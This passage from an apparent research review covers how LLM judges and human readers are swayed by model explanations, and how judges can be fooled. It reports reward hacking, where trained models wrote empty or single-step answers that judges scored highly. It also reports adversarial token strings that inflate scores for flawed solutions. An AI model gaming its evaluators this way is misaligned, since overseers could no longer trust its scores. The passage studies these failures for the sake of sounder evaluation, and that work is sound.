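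To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling answers apart or just more accepting, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *r* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)

*c* = ½[*z*(*w*) + *z*(*r*)]

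A higher *d*′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. A lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily, whether they are correct or not. Calculated from the average shares in the table, *d*′ rises from 0.54 to 0.63 and *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.88 when a chain of thought is added. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes separately for each judge, *c* fell by 0.45 on average, and the change in *d*′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

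Two controls show that the content of the explanation mattered. The judges became slightly less accepting when they saw a generic text that mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and much less accepting when they saw an explanation taken from another question. Adding a plausible explanation led the judges to accept 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10 per cent for the generic text.

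The judges Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of images. Explanations sometimes misled the other judges even on easy questions. The judges answered these correctly 93.2 per cent of the time on their own, but persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent.

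Four people then rated a sample of 60 items without knowing which condition each came from. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it read as reasoning for its answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The chains of thought and persuasive arguments averaged 4.5, and the controls averaged 1.9. These ratings are compatible with the judges' errors, because an explanation that misdescribes the image can still be good reasoning for a wrong answer.

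One judge should therefore not score coherence and correctness in a single pass. An evaluator can first have a judge check the answer against the evidence without seeing the rationale, and have the rationale scored separately. Hiding the rationale should reduce accuracy little on average, because the explanations did not clearly help judges tell correct answers from wrong ones. It may reduce accuracy more in fact-checking, where a rationale can point to the decisive sentence in a long document. Warnings in the prompt are less dependable. Telling judges to be conservative raised the rate at which one model rejected wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another model's rate by 1 point.

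### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, found signs of this in question-answering systems that explain their answers. Scores based on similarity to human-written explanations became less informative the more often researchers used them.

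The same objection applies to formal properties. A model can avoid contradictions by writing almost nothing, and it can make its argument acceptable by omitting every objection. Models trained on a judge's scores have shown this kind of behaviour. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and rewarded it only for high scores from a process reward model. The scores rose above 0.9, while fewer than 4 per cent of the answers were correct. The Skywork reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, while one from the Qwen family encouraged very short texts that avoided errors by saying little.

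*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which a model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that its judge scored highly. Another model learned to write one step and stop. After a change to the training, it put its whole solution in one long step, which leaves a step-by-step judge no separate steps to score.

The usual response is to use several independent checks, so that a text that wrongly passes one will fail another. Tiwari and colleagues' results support this to some extent, because their two reward models missed different faults. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question sharply lowered Skywork's score but hardly changed Qwen's. Qwen was stricter about some false assumptions inserted into the reasoning, though it too missed many of them.

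A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found for the small Skywork model often contained words like "Therefore" and "Thus", and raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.95. They found no string that worked on Qwen, but Qwen was the model that rewarded nearly empty texts during training.

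Different kinds of checks are more likely to be independent than two similar reward models. A solver can test validity, a program can look for cycles, and a judge that never sees the rationale can assess the answer. Combining checks produces more false alarms, as it did for Mei and Douglas. If developers train a model on all the checks, the combination also becomes a new target, so evaluators need to keep some checks out of training.

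### Judging and reading a graph

A judge or reader may find the important step faster if a text's structure is visible. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 12 reasoning traces per question from four small open models, turned each trace into a graph and merged equivalent steps. The graph groups each step's premises into sets, so it can distinguish linked premises from independent reasons. A step's weight is the share of traces that contain it, multiplied by the average weight of the premises in its best-supported set. For example, a step that occurs in 8 of 12 traces and has premises with an average weight of 0.5 gets 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. A starting fact's weight is the share of traces that contain it.

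Choosing the highest-weighted answer was correct 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for a simple majority vote. Parulekar and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 compare the best-supported graph for each chosen answer with a random graph for the same answer. After adjustment for length, it chose the best-supported graph with probability 0.61, where 0.5 would mean no preference. This is a modest preference for steps that several models share. Both options were graphs, so the result does not show that graphs are better than prose.

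The researchers compared three formats in a study with 18 student volunteers: the graphs for the two leading answers, the 12 raw traces with a vote count, and a transcript of a debate between models. Each volunteer read two questions in each format and had to find the central step behind the majority's answer and the point where the two leading answers diverged.

| | Graphs | Traces and votes | Debate |
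|---|---|---|---|
| Steps identified correctly | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per question | 3.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would prefer the graphs in future. The graphs saved time without improving comprehension, and the study did not measure whether readers could tell if the answer was right.

A high weight can also mislead a reader. Parulekar and colleagues warn that it measures "corroboration, not verification", because an error that several models share gains weight just as a correct step does. For one tax-law question, eight of the 12 traces contained the error of treating Alice as the taxpayer and ended in the wrong answer. The graph is still useful because it shows the step at which the other four traces diverged.

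### What readers gain

Readers may prefer and understand an explanation without making better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which written explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

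In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues compared people's decisions with the correct answers. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups for each task also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's decisions, but they made participants follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues call the acceptance of incorrect output overreliance.

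An average can conceal this effect. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If both differences were real, explanations would improve the overall result whenever more than about a third of the advice was correct, even though people would catch slightly fewer errors. Researchers therefore need to report decisions about correct and incorrect advice separately, as with the machine judges.

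Explanations that contain visible inconsistencies or argue both sides help people reject wrong answers. Both give readers a reason to doubt the answer. A formal check could do the same by pointing out a contradiction or an unanswered objection. Marusich and colleagues' experiment does not show whether such a warning would improve decisions, because participants saw only the model's own explanation.
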